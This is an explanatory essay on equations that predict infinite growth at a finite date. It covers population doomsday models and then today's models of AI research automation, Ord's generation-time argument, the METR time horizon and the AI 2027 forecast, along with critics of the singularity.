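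But they had a serious purpose. Pessimists at the time expected population growth to end in famine. They replied that technology had kept people fed for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The authors wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep births level with deaths, which meant an average of slightly more than two children per family. Their subtitle predicts an infinite population only if growth continues as it had for the previous two thousand years. In 1960 Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" in the infinity and was using it to draw attention to the problem.

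The formula gives 62 trillion people on the day before doomsday, with about 2.2 square metres of land each. Biological limits would have stopped this growth earlier. Two years before doomsday, the population would have to grow at a rate of 50% a year, which would require every woman and girl on Earth to have a baby every year and nobody to die.

### How the curve ended

On 13 November 2026 the world's population was about 8.3 billion and growing by about 0.8% a year. The table compares the formula with the actual population.

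| Year | Von Foerster's curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |

For about thirty years the world's population was larger than forecast, and in 1987 it was still slightly larger. But its growth had stopped following the equation some twenty years before its size looked wrong. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, note that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970. On a hyperbola the rate has to keep rising, in this case from 1.7% in 1970 to 3.6% in 1999 and 29% in 2023.

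Yakovenko, a physicist, examined population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of the population N, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero on the date of the blow-up. He found that the population had followed two hyperbolas, whereas von Foerster had assumed that one fitted the past two thousand years. The earlier one would not have blown up until the year 3130. Around 1693 growth became about four times as fast, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000 the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, only a few years after von Foerster's date, but after 2000 they bend away from it.

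Yakovenko also explains why the hyperbola had to end. At 300 years before the predicted infinity, the population grows at a rate that would multiply it by about 2.7 in 300 years. At 30 years before, the same increase would take 30 years, much less than a human lifetime. He argues that a population cannot keep changing faster than its members live and die. Von Neumann made a similar point about human reaction times, since a minimum time for each step rules out a blow-up.

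Yakovenko's forecast is less convincing. He replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and then a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The population already seems to be slightly above that maximum, and the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. His curve also puts the fastest percentage growth in about 1998, nearly thirty years after it actually happened.

### From people to money

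In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a clearer mechanism than von Foerster's vague coalitions. Johansen and Sornette summarise his argument. He assumed that people always live at subsistence level, so better technology supports more people instead of making them richer. He also assumed that every person has the same chance of having a useful idea, so the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the population. The percentage growth rate of the population is then proportional to its size, which gives the r = 2 equation.

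Kremer's model also explains why technology advanced faster in Eurasia and Africa than in the Americas, and faster in the Americas than in Australia or Tasmania. These regions were cut off from one another for thousands of years, and the ones with more people made more progress. The model suggests why the blow-up never came. Once people have fewer children as they get richer, extra output no longer leads to extra people, which breaks the feedback loop between population and technology.

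Johansen and Sornette fitted power-law curves to the world's population and economic output since the year 0, and to several stock indices, including the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. They concluded that population and the economy share a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years.

The predicted date depends on how the curve is fitted. A plain power law fitted to the population gave 2078. The authors then added oscillations in which each cycle is just over a third as long as the one before, and found two solutions, 2056 and 2079. They preferred 2056 because it fitted better. Their curve for the Dow has a finite value on the critical date, and only its slope is infinite. It predicted a Dow of 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020, but the index ended 2020 at about 30,600.

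Johansen and Sornette call an infinite population "clearly impossible on a finite Earth". They take a singularity in an equation as a sign of a coming abrupt change of regime, such as water freezing. Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which in theory turns infinitely many times before it comes to rest. In practice it turns faster and faster until friction stops it. They interpret the slowdown in population growth since 1970 in the same way, as the rounding-off expected shortly before a critical point. The eighty years between 1970 and the predicted date count as short because they are only 4% of the period studied.

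This interpretation is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. Continued acceleration in growth would have supported the singularity, and Johansen and Sornette count the slowdown as support too.

In 2020, the researcher David Roodman fitted a related model to world output. The model included random shocks, so it produced a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not expect output to become infinite. He thought the result suggested that the world economy is unstable in the long run, and he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result.

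Some dates rest on much less evidence. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, mentions a formula that Gerald Hawkins based on five data points. It predicts "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking, with each interval a quarter as long as the one before. The formula gives mindsteps in 1543, 1926, 2021 and 2045, and infinitely many more by the end of 2053.

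### Solomonoff's infinity point

Equations for machines avoid one limit on population growth, because computers don't need time to mature. Chalmers credited both Solomonoff and Yudkowsky with the idea of a speed explosion, which reaches infinity after four years in Chalmers's example. The four-year sum is Yudkowsky's, while Solomonoff derived his infinity from an equation about money and researchers.

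Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts at a point when machines as capable as human computer scientists already exist. He calls the size of the computer science community c, counting people and machines together, and the computing power that a dollar buys x. Both start at 1. R is the amount spent on AI each year, where R = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community in one year at the starting price. He assumes that

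dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

According to the first equation, money adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community that stayed at its original size would double x every four years, as he thought was happening in 1985. Combining the two equations gives

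dc/dt = A(c² - 1)/2 + R

The squared term produces a blow-up for any spending (R) above zero, and more spending brings it forward. The community becomes infinite after about four and a half years if R is 1, after 11 years if R is 0.1, and after a little over 21 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff thought R = 0.1 was realistic, imagining spending of $10 million a year when 10,000 human-level machines would cost $100 million. With that value, the community takes more than five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size after nearly ten years, and a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the infinity.

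He didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and that the weak point here was probably the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price drops had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He added that "infinity is a bit high", but that growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years seemed very likely.

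Giving up the infinity therefore changes Solomonoff's date by only six weeks, as long as his equations hold until then. He asked readers to imagine that relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear fission, lasers and digital computers had all arrived in a single year. But the second equation also assumes that progress never gets harder, an assumption Hanson disputed in Vinge's case. A hundredfold increase depends on that assumption too, but only for a limited time.

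### Yudkowsky's four years

Yudkowsky opens his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" by asking what happens if computing speed doubles every two years and computer-based AIs start to do the research (quoted in Papworth 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*). As in Chalmers's later version, each doubling takes half as much calendar time as the one before, so the doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years in total. This assumes that the researchers move to faster machines only after each doubling is complete. If they speed up continuously, computing speed follows the r = 2 equation and reaches infinity in 2.9 years.

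Yudkowsky seems to have meant infinity literally at the time. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Hanson (1996) answers a message in which Yudkowsky wrote that smarter beings can invent still smarter ones, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". In the same message, Yudkowsky predicted that computer power will become infinite four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence. He added that speed alone, without any increase in intelligence, is enough to outrun any task, however steeply its difficulty rises.

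The last claim is true of a machine with unlimited speed, which could finish any finite task. But the series produces unlimited speed only if each doubling takes the same two years of work. Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the doublings.

Two years later, during the debate about Vinge, Hanson quoted the essay on the same email list. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, answered that the passage was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was "not a technical argument in favor of it". He wrote that the scenario itself wasn't plausible, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would exactly match human researchers' abilities and doubling time.

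He had given up the infinity but still expected progress to be at least as dramatic. He called the scenario a "pessimistic projection" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed.

In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered how much computers speed up the design of better computers. He asked what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel could only use machines from 1998. He thought anyone who expected progress, measured in transistors added per year, to drop to roughly its 1998 level would be "way off base". This suggests that faster tools speed up chip design much less than proportionally. It does not settle the case in the essay, though, because the researchers there run on the chips they design, so faster chips would make them think faster, which is not true of Intel's engineers.

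### How little feedback a blow-up needs

Moravec's 1999 equations assumed very strong feedback, in which every addition to knowledge multiplied the speed of computers. Sandberg reports that Moravec considered this far too optimistic and then tried weaker versions.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, settles on a single family of equations, dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1. The solution, x = (n/(n - t))^n, blows up when t reaches n. If n is 1, the exponent is 2 and x blows up at t = 1. Moravec recalled being "surprised that merely setting it [the exponent] to 2 produced a singularity". If n is 100, the exponent is only 1.01, but x still blows up, at t = 100.

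As with the earlier r = 1.1 curve, the feedback is so weak that the approach to infinity is almost invisible at first. Moravec also scaled away all the constants to keep the equations simple, so t is not in years and his formula does not give a date for the infinity.

Sandberg's survey shows that results like this are common. A quantity typically blows up if it contributes to its own growth with increasing returns, meaning that doubling it more than doubles its speed of growth. Some economists therefore rule out blow-ups from the start. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen studied knowledge whose speed of growth is a power of its current level. They required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and that it not have been zero at any finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 violates the first condition and an exponent below 1 violates the second, so only exactly exponential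 growth is left.

Sandberg objects that nobody should expect such a simplified model to hold for all time. It may describe growth well for centuries and then stop applying, just as theories of gravity contain singularities but are still useful everywhere else. He would judge a model mainly by how well it fits the past and present. This is reasonable, but a good fit doesn't guarantee that a model will stay accurate for long. Von Foerster's curve matched nearly two thousand years of population estimates to within about 7%, yet its growth law failed about ten years after he published it.

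### Infinity by definition

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, defines a "strong" singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time, and a "weak" one as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence.

Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits prevent AI from becoming infinite in practice, but he thinks the strong definition is still useful. A vertical asymptote can model a sudden change of regime, and the model may be accurate for a limited period even if it fails later. People also disagree about how to measure intelligence and how much of it would amount to a singularity. He argues that the strong definition removes this ambiguity, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold anyone could propose.

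Kendiukhov's example begins in 2019 and uses processor performance as a rough measure of AI. He assumes that the human brain is 100 times ahead and that performance doubles every 18 months. For the first ten years, people do the engineering, so growth is exponential. Once AI has caught up, it takes over the engineering and the growth law changes to A². The blow-up follows 2.16 years later, at around 2030. Kendiukhov regards this date as a lower bound, partly because raw computing power is not intelligence and partly because the feedback may be weaker than he assumed.

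In this model, AI is a hundred times as capable as humans eight days before the infinity and a thousand times as capable nineteen hours before it. The choice of threshold therefore hardly affects the date, which is the best argument for his definition. Kurzweil's date depends more on the threshold, because on his curve it takes about seven years to go from a million times human capacity to a billion.

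The advantage disappears if the growth law fails before AI gets that far. Kendiukhov agrees that AI will always be finite, so a strong singularity can never strictly happen. Deciding whether something close enough has happened still requires choosing a threshold.

He also found that the date is sensitive to random fluctuations. When he added them to the equation, the explosion came after anywhere from 25 to 200 periods in one set of simulations, and in some runs it never came. Moderate fluctuations also made hyperbolic growth look exponential, so a record that looks exponential doesn't support a blow-up but is only weak evidence against one.

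### What the infinities were for

Von Foerster used infinity as a warning. He had only described what would happen if population growth continued as before, and he was trying to persuade people to stop it, so he is not refuted by 13 November passing without incident. He was wrong to think that stopping it would get harder every year. The growth rate began to fall about a decade later, though the world never built a peoplo-stat.

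Solomonoff, Johansen and Sornette, and Roodman took the infinity to mean that the model would stop working. That claim is not very informative without a prediction of what will happen instead. Solomonoff gave the best one, a hundredfold increase that one could in principle measure. Johansen and Sornette offered scenarios that included a severe recession, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the settlement of other planets. It is hard to think of a future that would contradict all of them.

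Kendiukhov's infinity is a definition, so no observation could show it to be wrong. Moravec was mostly interested in which equations blow up.

Very few people have forecast a literal infinity. Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among nine meanings of "singularity" and comments that few people, if any, find it plausible. Besides Yudkowsky in 1996, the clearest candidate is the physicist Frank Tipler, whom Sandberg mentions in a footnote as a possible exception. In his Omega Point theory, Tipler predicts that the amount of information will become infinite as the universe collapses at the end of time. A clock would measure a finite time until then, but the minds inside would experience endless time, so they would never reach the date.

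## Do today's models of self-improving AI contain an infinity?

Most of them do, although hardly anyone who works with them expects it to happen. Since 2025, economists and AI forecasters have been modelling what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Like Solomonoff and Moravec before them, they often arrive at an equation that becomes infinite at a particular date. Toby Ord, who examines these equations in his Forethought paper, is "not sure whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen". He says modellers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before that date.

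### More efficiency, more researchers

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that AI progress could accelerate once AI can do all the work of AI research, even if nobody builds more chips. They reasoned that the feedback from AI improving AI might outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

The usual model starts with the supply of AI labour, L, which equals C times A. C is the available computing power ("compute"), and A is the efficiency of the AI software, meaning how much research it does per unit of compute. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. OpenAI's computers could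 therefore do the work of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Doubling the software's efficiency would raise that to 40 million with the same computers.

The model then needs a rule for how research produces progress. The economist Charles Jones proposed this one in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1-β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers add at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%, because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time A doubles, the same researchers achieve only half the previous percentage growth.

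With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. But if AI systems do the research, L equals CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ-β)

With C fixed, this is the basic growth equation again, and its exponent r is 1 + λ - β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of new ideas divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β, and A then becomes infinite at a date. (Papers on the subject often use the letter r for the ratio λ/β and say that progress accelerates when r is above 1, which is the same condition.)

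In the table, the first doubling always takes 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Exponent of A | Each doubling takes | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% as long as the last | month 19 |
| 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 93% as long as the last | month 67 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | as long as the last | never |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 115% as long as the last | never |

The first row uses values from a paper by Chan and 21 colleagues, including Eth and Davidson. The paper averages estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The 4.5 months is an estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of AI training. With these values, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so what now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

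Chan and colleagues stop the calculation there. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, continue it to the infinity, which comes after 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, or after 16.65 months if the 4.5 months instead describes the growth rate at the start. They also study a version in which separate improvements arrive at random, and arrive more often as A rises. The infinity then has a range of possible dates. If each improvement doubles A, the standard deviation is about 37% of the expected time left, whether that time is ten months or ten days. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

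The estimates behind the first row are shaky. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for λ/β start at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so two of the three include values at which progress slows down. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's theory, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Compute grew along with the research workforce over the period the data cover, so Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to software research may have come from more compute. If λ were 1, the blow-up would come after about 26 months if the ratio λ/β stayed the same, but would never come if β stayed at 1.01.

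### What the modellers do with the infinity

Chan and colleagues say infinite progress in finite time is impossible, because people or machines have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. They also say that λ/β must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, though they don't know how much progress is possible before then. Davidson and Tom Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes such a limit, expressed as the distance from today's software to the best that is effectively possible.

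Other work uses the word "singularity" without much comment. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the model to an economy in which research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output funds more research. In their simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and this "generates a singularity within six years". They define explosive growth as super-exponential growth, which need not involve an infinity. But according to Chan and colleagues, the conditions that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive are for quantities that become infinite in finite time.

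The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished these two outcomes in 2017. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises for ever but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a particular date. Type I can happen if machines take over all production while technology improves independently at a steady rate. The economy's growth rate then rises in step with technology. If technology improves by 2% a year, an economy that starts out growing at 3% a year will be growing at about 22% after a century and 164% after two. Kurzweil's preferred equation has the same form. Type II can happen if machines also do the research, because more output then means more machines, which improve technology and so raise output again.

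Only Type II is a finite-time blow-up. But an equation of the form dA/dt = kA^r can't produce Type I, because any r above 1 gives a blow-up. A modeller who chooses this form and finds that growth accelerates will therefore get an infinity, whether or not there is reason to believe in one.

### Improvement comes in cycles

Ord's main objection is that these equations treat feedback as instantaneous. An AI system that finds a better way to train AI doesn't immediately become more capable. A person or machine first has to design the next system, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

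A continuous model often works well even when there is a delay in the feedback. If a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, for example, the feedback gets louder in steps of only about a tenth of a second. But a cycle of AI development may take months.

In the r = 2 example from the beginning of this report, A starts at 1, grows at 0.1A² a year and becomes infinite at year 10. We can add a delay by having the gains arrive only once a year. At the end of each year, A then increases by 0.1A², calculated from its value at the start of that year.

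| Year | Continuous feedback | Yearly feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 14 | | 398 |
| 16 | | 26 million |
| 17 | | 70 trillion |

The yearly version never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite number of years and each adds a finite amount. This holds however large the gains are, and even if the cycles get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length, such as one second. The growth is still super-exponential, and by year 17 the difference between it and infinite growth would matter to few people.

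Ord turns this into a theorem. If A improves in cycles, it blows up at a date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

The first ensures that infinitely many cycles are complete by some date, and the second ensures that they carry A past every finite level. Neither can make up for a shortfall in the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In one, the nth cycle takes 1/n years, and each cycle multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth cycle takes almost the same time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A.

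Suppose both loops start with A at 1. After four cycles, or slightly more than two years, A has 620 digits in the first loop and is about 3 in the second. But the first loop never blows up, because its cycle times in years, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., have no finite total. The second blows up after about 100 years, although A is still below 100 in year 60. During the first two years, the first loop would matter far more to the people living through them.

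Generation time also differs from doubling time, which AI forecasters usually quote. In the yearly example, A doubles almost 11 times during year 16 and 21 times during year 17, so the average doubling time falls from about five weeks to less than three. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but the generation time stays at one year and A is always finite.

So the question is how short a cycle of AI research could become. In Ord's examples, a new technology to replace the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, a better way to train a model takes months, and a change to the software that lets a model use tools takes seconds. He thinks the very short cycles would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed, and that every cycle probably has some minimum duration.

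Eth and Davidson note that algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI might keep shortening them. Ord accepts that this could in principle shorten the cycles fast enough for a blow-up, but says Eth and Davidson don't suggest it could continue indefinitely. Chan and colleagues say training runs can currently take three months or more. One way around this is to keep improving the same model after its main training, but they find it unclear how far that can go.

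Li and colleagues find the same effect in the standard model. If the AI workforce reflects the value of A at some fixed time in the past, A never blows up, however short the delay, and in the long run it follows a double exponential. With the estimates above and a delay of three months, the number of digits in A would eventually grow by about 39% every three months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model but also finds that the length of the development cycle limits acceleration once research is fast enough.

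The infinity also depends on an assumption in Jones's equation that enough researchers can make progress as fast as you like. The economist Phil Trammell challenges this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), using the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over. At any moment, only so many researchers can usefully work at once, though better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise that limit.

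If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, a slower explosion still occurs. If it rises more slowly still, automation may produce faster exponential growth but no continuing acceleration. Trammell doesn't know which case applies to AI research, and says that hardly anybody has studied the question. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

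Ord's own guess at the shape of an explosion contains no infinity. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over and the cycles shorten, growth becomes super-exponential. Once the cycles are about as short as they can be, growth is exponential again but much faster, and finally it levels off near some ceiling. He adds that the process could be dangerous even without these changes in the pattern of growth. If AI only sped up research tenfold, society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

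### What is it that becomes infinite?

In the standard model, A measures efficiency. If A became infinite, a fixed number of chips could do the work of infinitely many researchers, but the researchers would be no cleverer than before. Ord therefore calls this a "labour explosion" and says nobody has yet used the model to describe an explosion of intelligence. He regards the labour explosion as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

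*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model lets more researchers substitute for better ones. In that model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the papers on OpenAI's first GPT models. Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at very high speed raises a similar doubt. But if one excellent researcher is worth more than any crowd of mediocre ones, improvements in capability matter more than the model assumes, so the objection doesn't show that progress would be slower than in the model. Chan and colleagues list this among the reasons the true returns to research could be higher than estimated.

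If A is meant to measure intelligence itself, somebody has to choose a scale. Chess Elo ratings, for example, are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. If a program's strength doubles every year on the basic measure, its Elo rating rises by about 120 points a year, so its improvement is exponential on the basic measure but linear in Elo. Ord points out that the choice of scale affects whether there is a blow-up less than it affects the rate of growth, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together.

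But this holds only if both scales are open-ended. Mean time between failures, for instance, has only a coordinate singularity, because it becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. A system that fails once in a million tasks is already 99.9999% reliable.

### The METR time horizon and AI 2027

One of the best-known measures of AI progress works in a similar way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts need for the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long experts need for tasks that the system completes half the time. According to Chan and colleagues, the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three months.

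If a system had a constant 1% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, its horizon would be about 69 hours. With a 0.01% chance, it would be about 6,900 hours, or more than three working years. With no chance of failure, or if the system could always recover from its mistakes, the horizon would be infinite.

Ord doubts that an infinite horizon would amount to superintelligence, or even to human intelligence across the board. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be uncreative or slow to learn from new examples. Ord also thinks a rising horizon is unlikely to drive generation times towards zero, because the horizon measures how long a task a system can handle, not how fast the system works. Measurement is a practical problem too, because METR's tasks take people 16 hours at most, and METR says its current test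 can't estimate longer horizons.

AI 2027, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, started the dispute over the infinity. It came with a forecast of when AI would surpass the best human programmers, and one of the forecast's methods extended METR's trend. In the exponential version, every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, while in the super-exponential version each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

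The doubling times in that version are T, 0.9T, 0.81T and so on, which add up to 10T. If the horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a working month in month 22, a working year in month 27 and a century of work in month 34. It becomes infinite in month 40, and the formula has no meaning after that. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent r of about 1.15.

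In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long criticism of the forecast. One complaint was that the super-exponential curve goes to infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is today. If the horizon in the example above started at one second instead of one hour, it would be 3,600 times shorter, but it would still reach infinity in month 40 and would reach a working month only 13 months later. On the exponential curve, the delay would be almost four years. The blogger also thought the arguments for the super-exponential curve were weak and that it fitted METR's past data badly.

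Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. But he and his colleagues defended the idea of an infinite horizon. An AI that can do anything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must become infinite at a finite date, which cannot happen on an exponential curve.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks an infinite horizon is absurd, but it doesn't support the forecast's date. The horizon could double at a steady rate for twenty years and shoot up only at the end. Or each doubling could take 2% less time than the last, instead of 10% less, and all the doublings together would take fifty times as long as the first. If the argument is right, the curve must bend upwards eventually, but the forecast depends on it bending now and by a particular amount.

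### Putting a ceiling on the curve

An equation that predicts an infinite value for a quantity that must be finite, such as the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run, must fail at some point. How much of the forecast fails with it depends on how high the limit on that quantity is.

With the estimates from Chan and colleagues and A starting at 1, the model reaches infinity after 19 months. Multiplying the growth rate by (1 - A/1,000,000) makes A level off at a million instead, because this factor is almost exactly 1 while A is small and falls to zero as A approaches a million. The table shows when A reaches various levels under this change, counted from the date when the original model reaches infinity.

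| Level of A | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39 days before | 35 minutes later than without |
| 100,000 | 6.5 days before | 6.1 days before |
| 500,000 | 3.5 days before | 2 days before |
| 990,000 | 2.7 days before | 3 days after |
| infinity | on the date | never |

The equation with the infinity is wrong about how the rise ends, but it predicts the time of a hundred-thousandfold rise to within half a day. Ord, like Sandberg, accepts a model that holds for only a limited time. He adds that a hyperbola may fit briefly and still cover a very large range of capabilities. He would count it as successful if it predicted that range better than equally simple alternatives and explained why growth was so fast.

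The table also shows why measurement could not confirm an infinity. An observer tracking A through its first thousandfold increase would have to time that increase to within 35 minutes in 18 months to tell the two curves apart. Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither establish nor rule out a blow-up without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

A low ceiling limits the acceleration much more. With a ceiling of one million, the percentage growth rate peaks at about 96 times its starting value. With a ceiling of 1,000 it peaks at about 6.5 times, and with a ceiling of 10 at about 1.2 times, which is too small an increase to call an explosion. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate requires a ceiling of this kind to be at least 3,000 times the efficiency of the software that starts the process.

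## Do critics refute an infinity that nobody claimed?

Some critics argue against an infinity that proponents never predicted, but few of them rely on that argument. One can test an objection by replacing "infinite" with "very large and fast" and seeing whether the objection still holds.

Five critics who bring up the mathematical meaning make good test cases. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten wrote a series of blog posts in early 2018, beginning with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis attacked Kurzweil's 2005 book in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and again in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). The novelist Ramez Naam debated the journalist George Dvorsky in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* (2014). Tim Tyler objected to the word in his essay *The Singularity is Nonsense*. The science writer Adam Becker wrote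 *Machines of Loving Grace*, the chapter on Kurzweil in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*.

| Critic | Claim the critic attributes to proponents | Quotes a proponent predicting infinity? | Does the argument work against "very large and fast"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten | Machine intelligence will explode; he considers a literal infinity first, then sets it aside | No | Yes |
| Modis | Exponential growth will continue far beyond today's level | No | Yes, if the ceiling is low |
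| Naam | A value jumps from a finite number to infinity | No | This objection doesn't, but his others do |
| Tyler | The word implies infinity, though hardly any futurist believes in it | No | The complaint about the word doesn't, but his doubts about a sudden takeoff do |
| Becker | Progress shoots off toward infinity (when he explains the name) or is exponential (everywhere else) | No | Yes, if the ceiling is low |

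Critics would have had trouble finding anyone to quote who claimed a literal infinity. The best candidate is Yudkowsky's 1996 message, but he had dropped the idea by 1998.

### Dividing by zero

Naam's first objection is the only one in the table that fails completely. He told Dvorsky that a mathematical singularity is "a divide-by-zero moment", when a value goes instantly from finite to infinite. He thought people could in principle build machines smarter than themselves, but said a machine twice as smart as a human couldn't make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky replied, "No one is claiming that," and said he expected AI to reach "a value that's pretty damned high in fairly short order".

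A machine that cannot become infinitely smart might still become vastly smarter than people within a year. Benford's resistive term from 1998 does not rule this out either.

Naam had better arguments, none of which involves an infinity. Many interesting computing problems are NP-hard, so in practice every known method can need exponentially more computing as the problem grows. If a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time. He also pointed to drug development, where progress has slowed exponentially, and to corporations, which already have some superhuman abilities and work at their own growth but haven't had runaway growth.

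Kurzweil had already published a partial answer in a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter. He cites an estimate by the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel that better algorithms made one kind of planning problem, mixed integer programming, about 30,000 times faster to solve between 1991 and 2008. Mixed integer programming is NP-hard too, so NP-hardness doesn't prevent large gains on the problems people want to solve. Naam's point still holds for the worst cases, where a 30,000-fold gain in speed is enough for only about 15 more parts.

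### Felten's missing category

Felten defines a literal singularity as a point where the rate of improvement in machine intelligence becomes infinite. He says he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting one. He ends his first post by asking what else the singularity might be and takes up that question in his second, so he does more than refute the infinity.

But his second post overstates what he had shown. He opens it by saying that he has "ruled out the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth", which leaves exponential growth as the obvious hypothesis. He had argued only against an infinity, and had even noted, correctly, that super-exponential growth doesn't have to produce one. He therefore hadn't ruled out growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date, such as Kurzweil's double exponential and the other curves that Ord describes in his Forethought paper.

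Felten's only evidence against such curves is his statement that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows super-exponentially over time. Human population is a large exception. In a comment under the first post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. At those rates, the doubling time falls from about 69,000 years to about 70. Christiano added that almost every measure of human output has behaved similarly over long periods.

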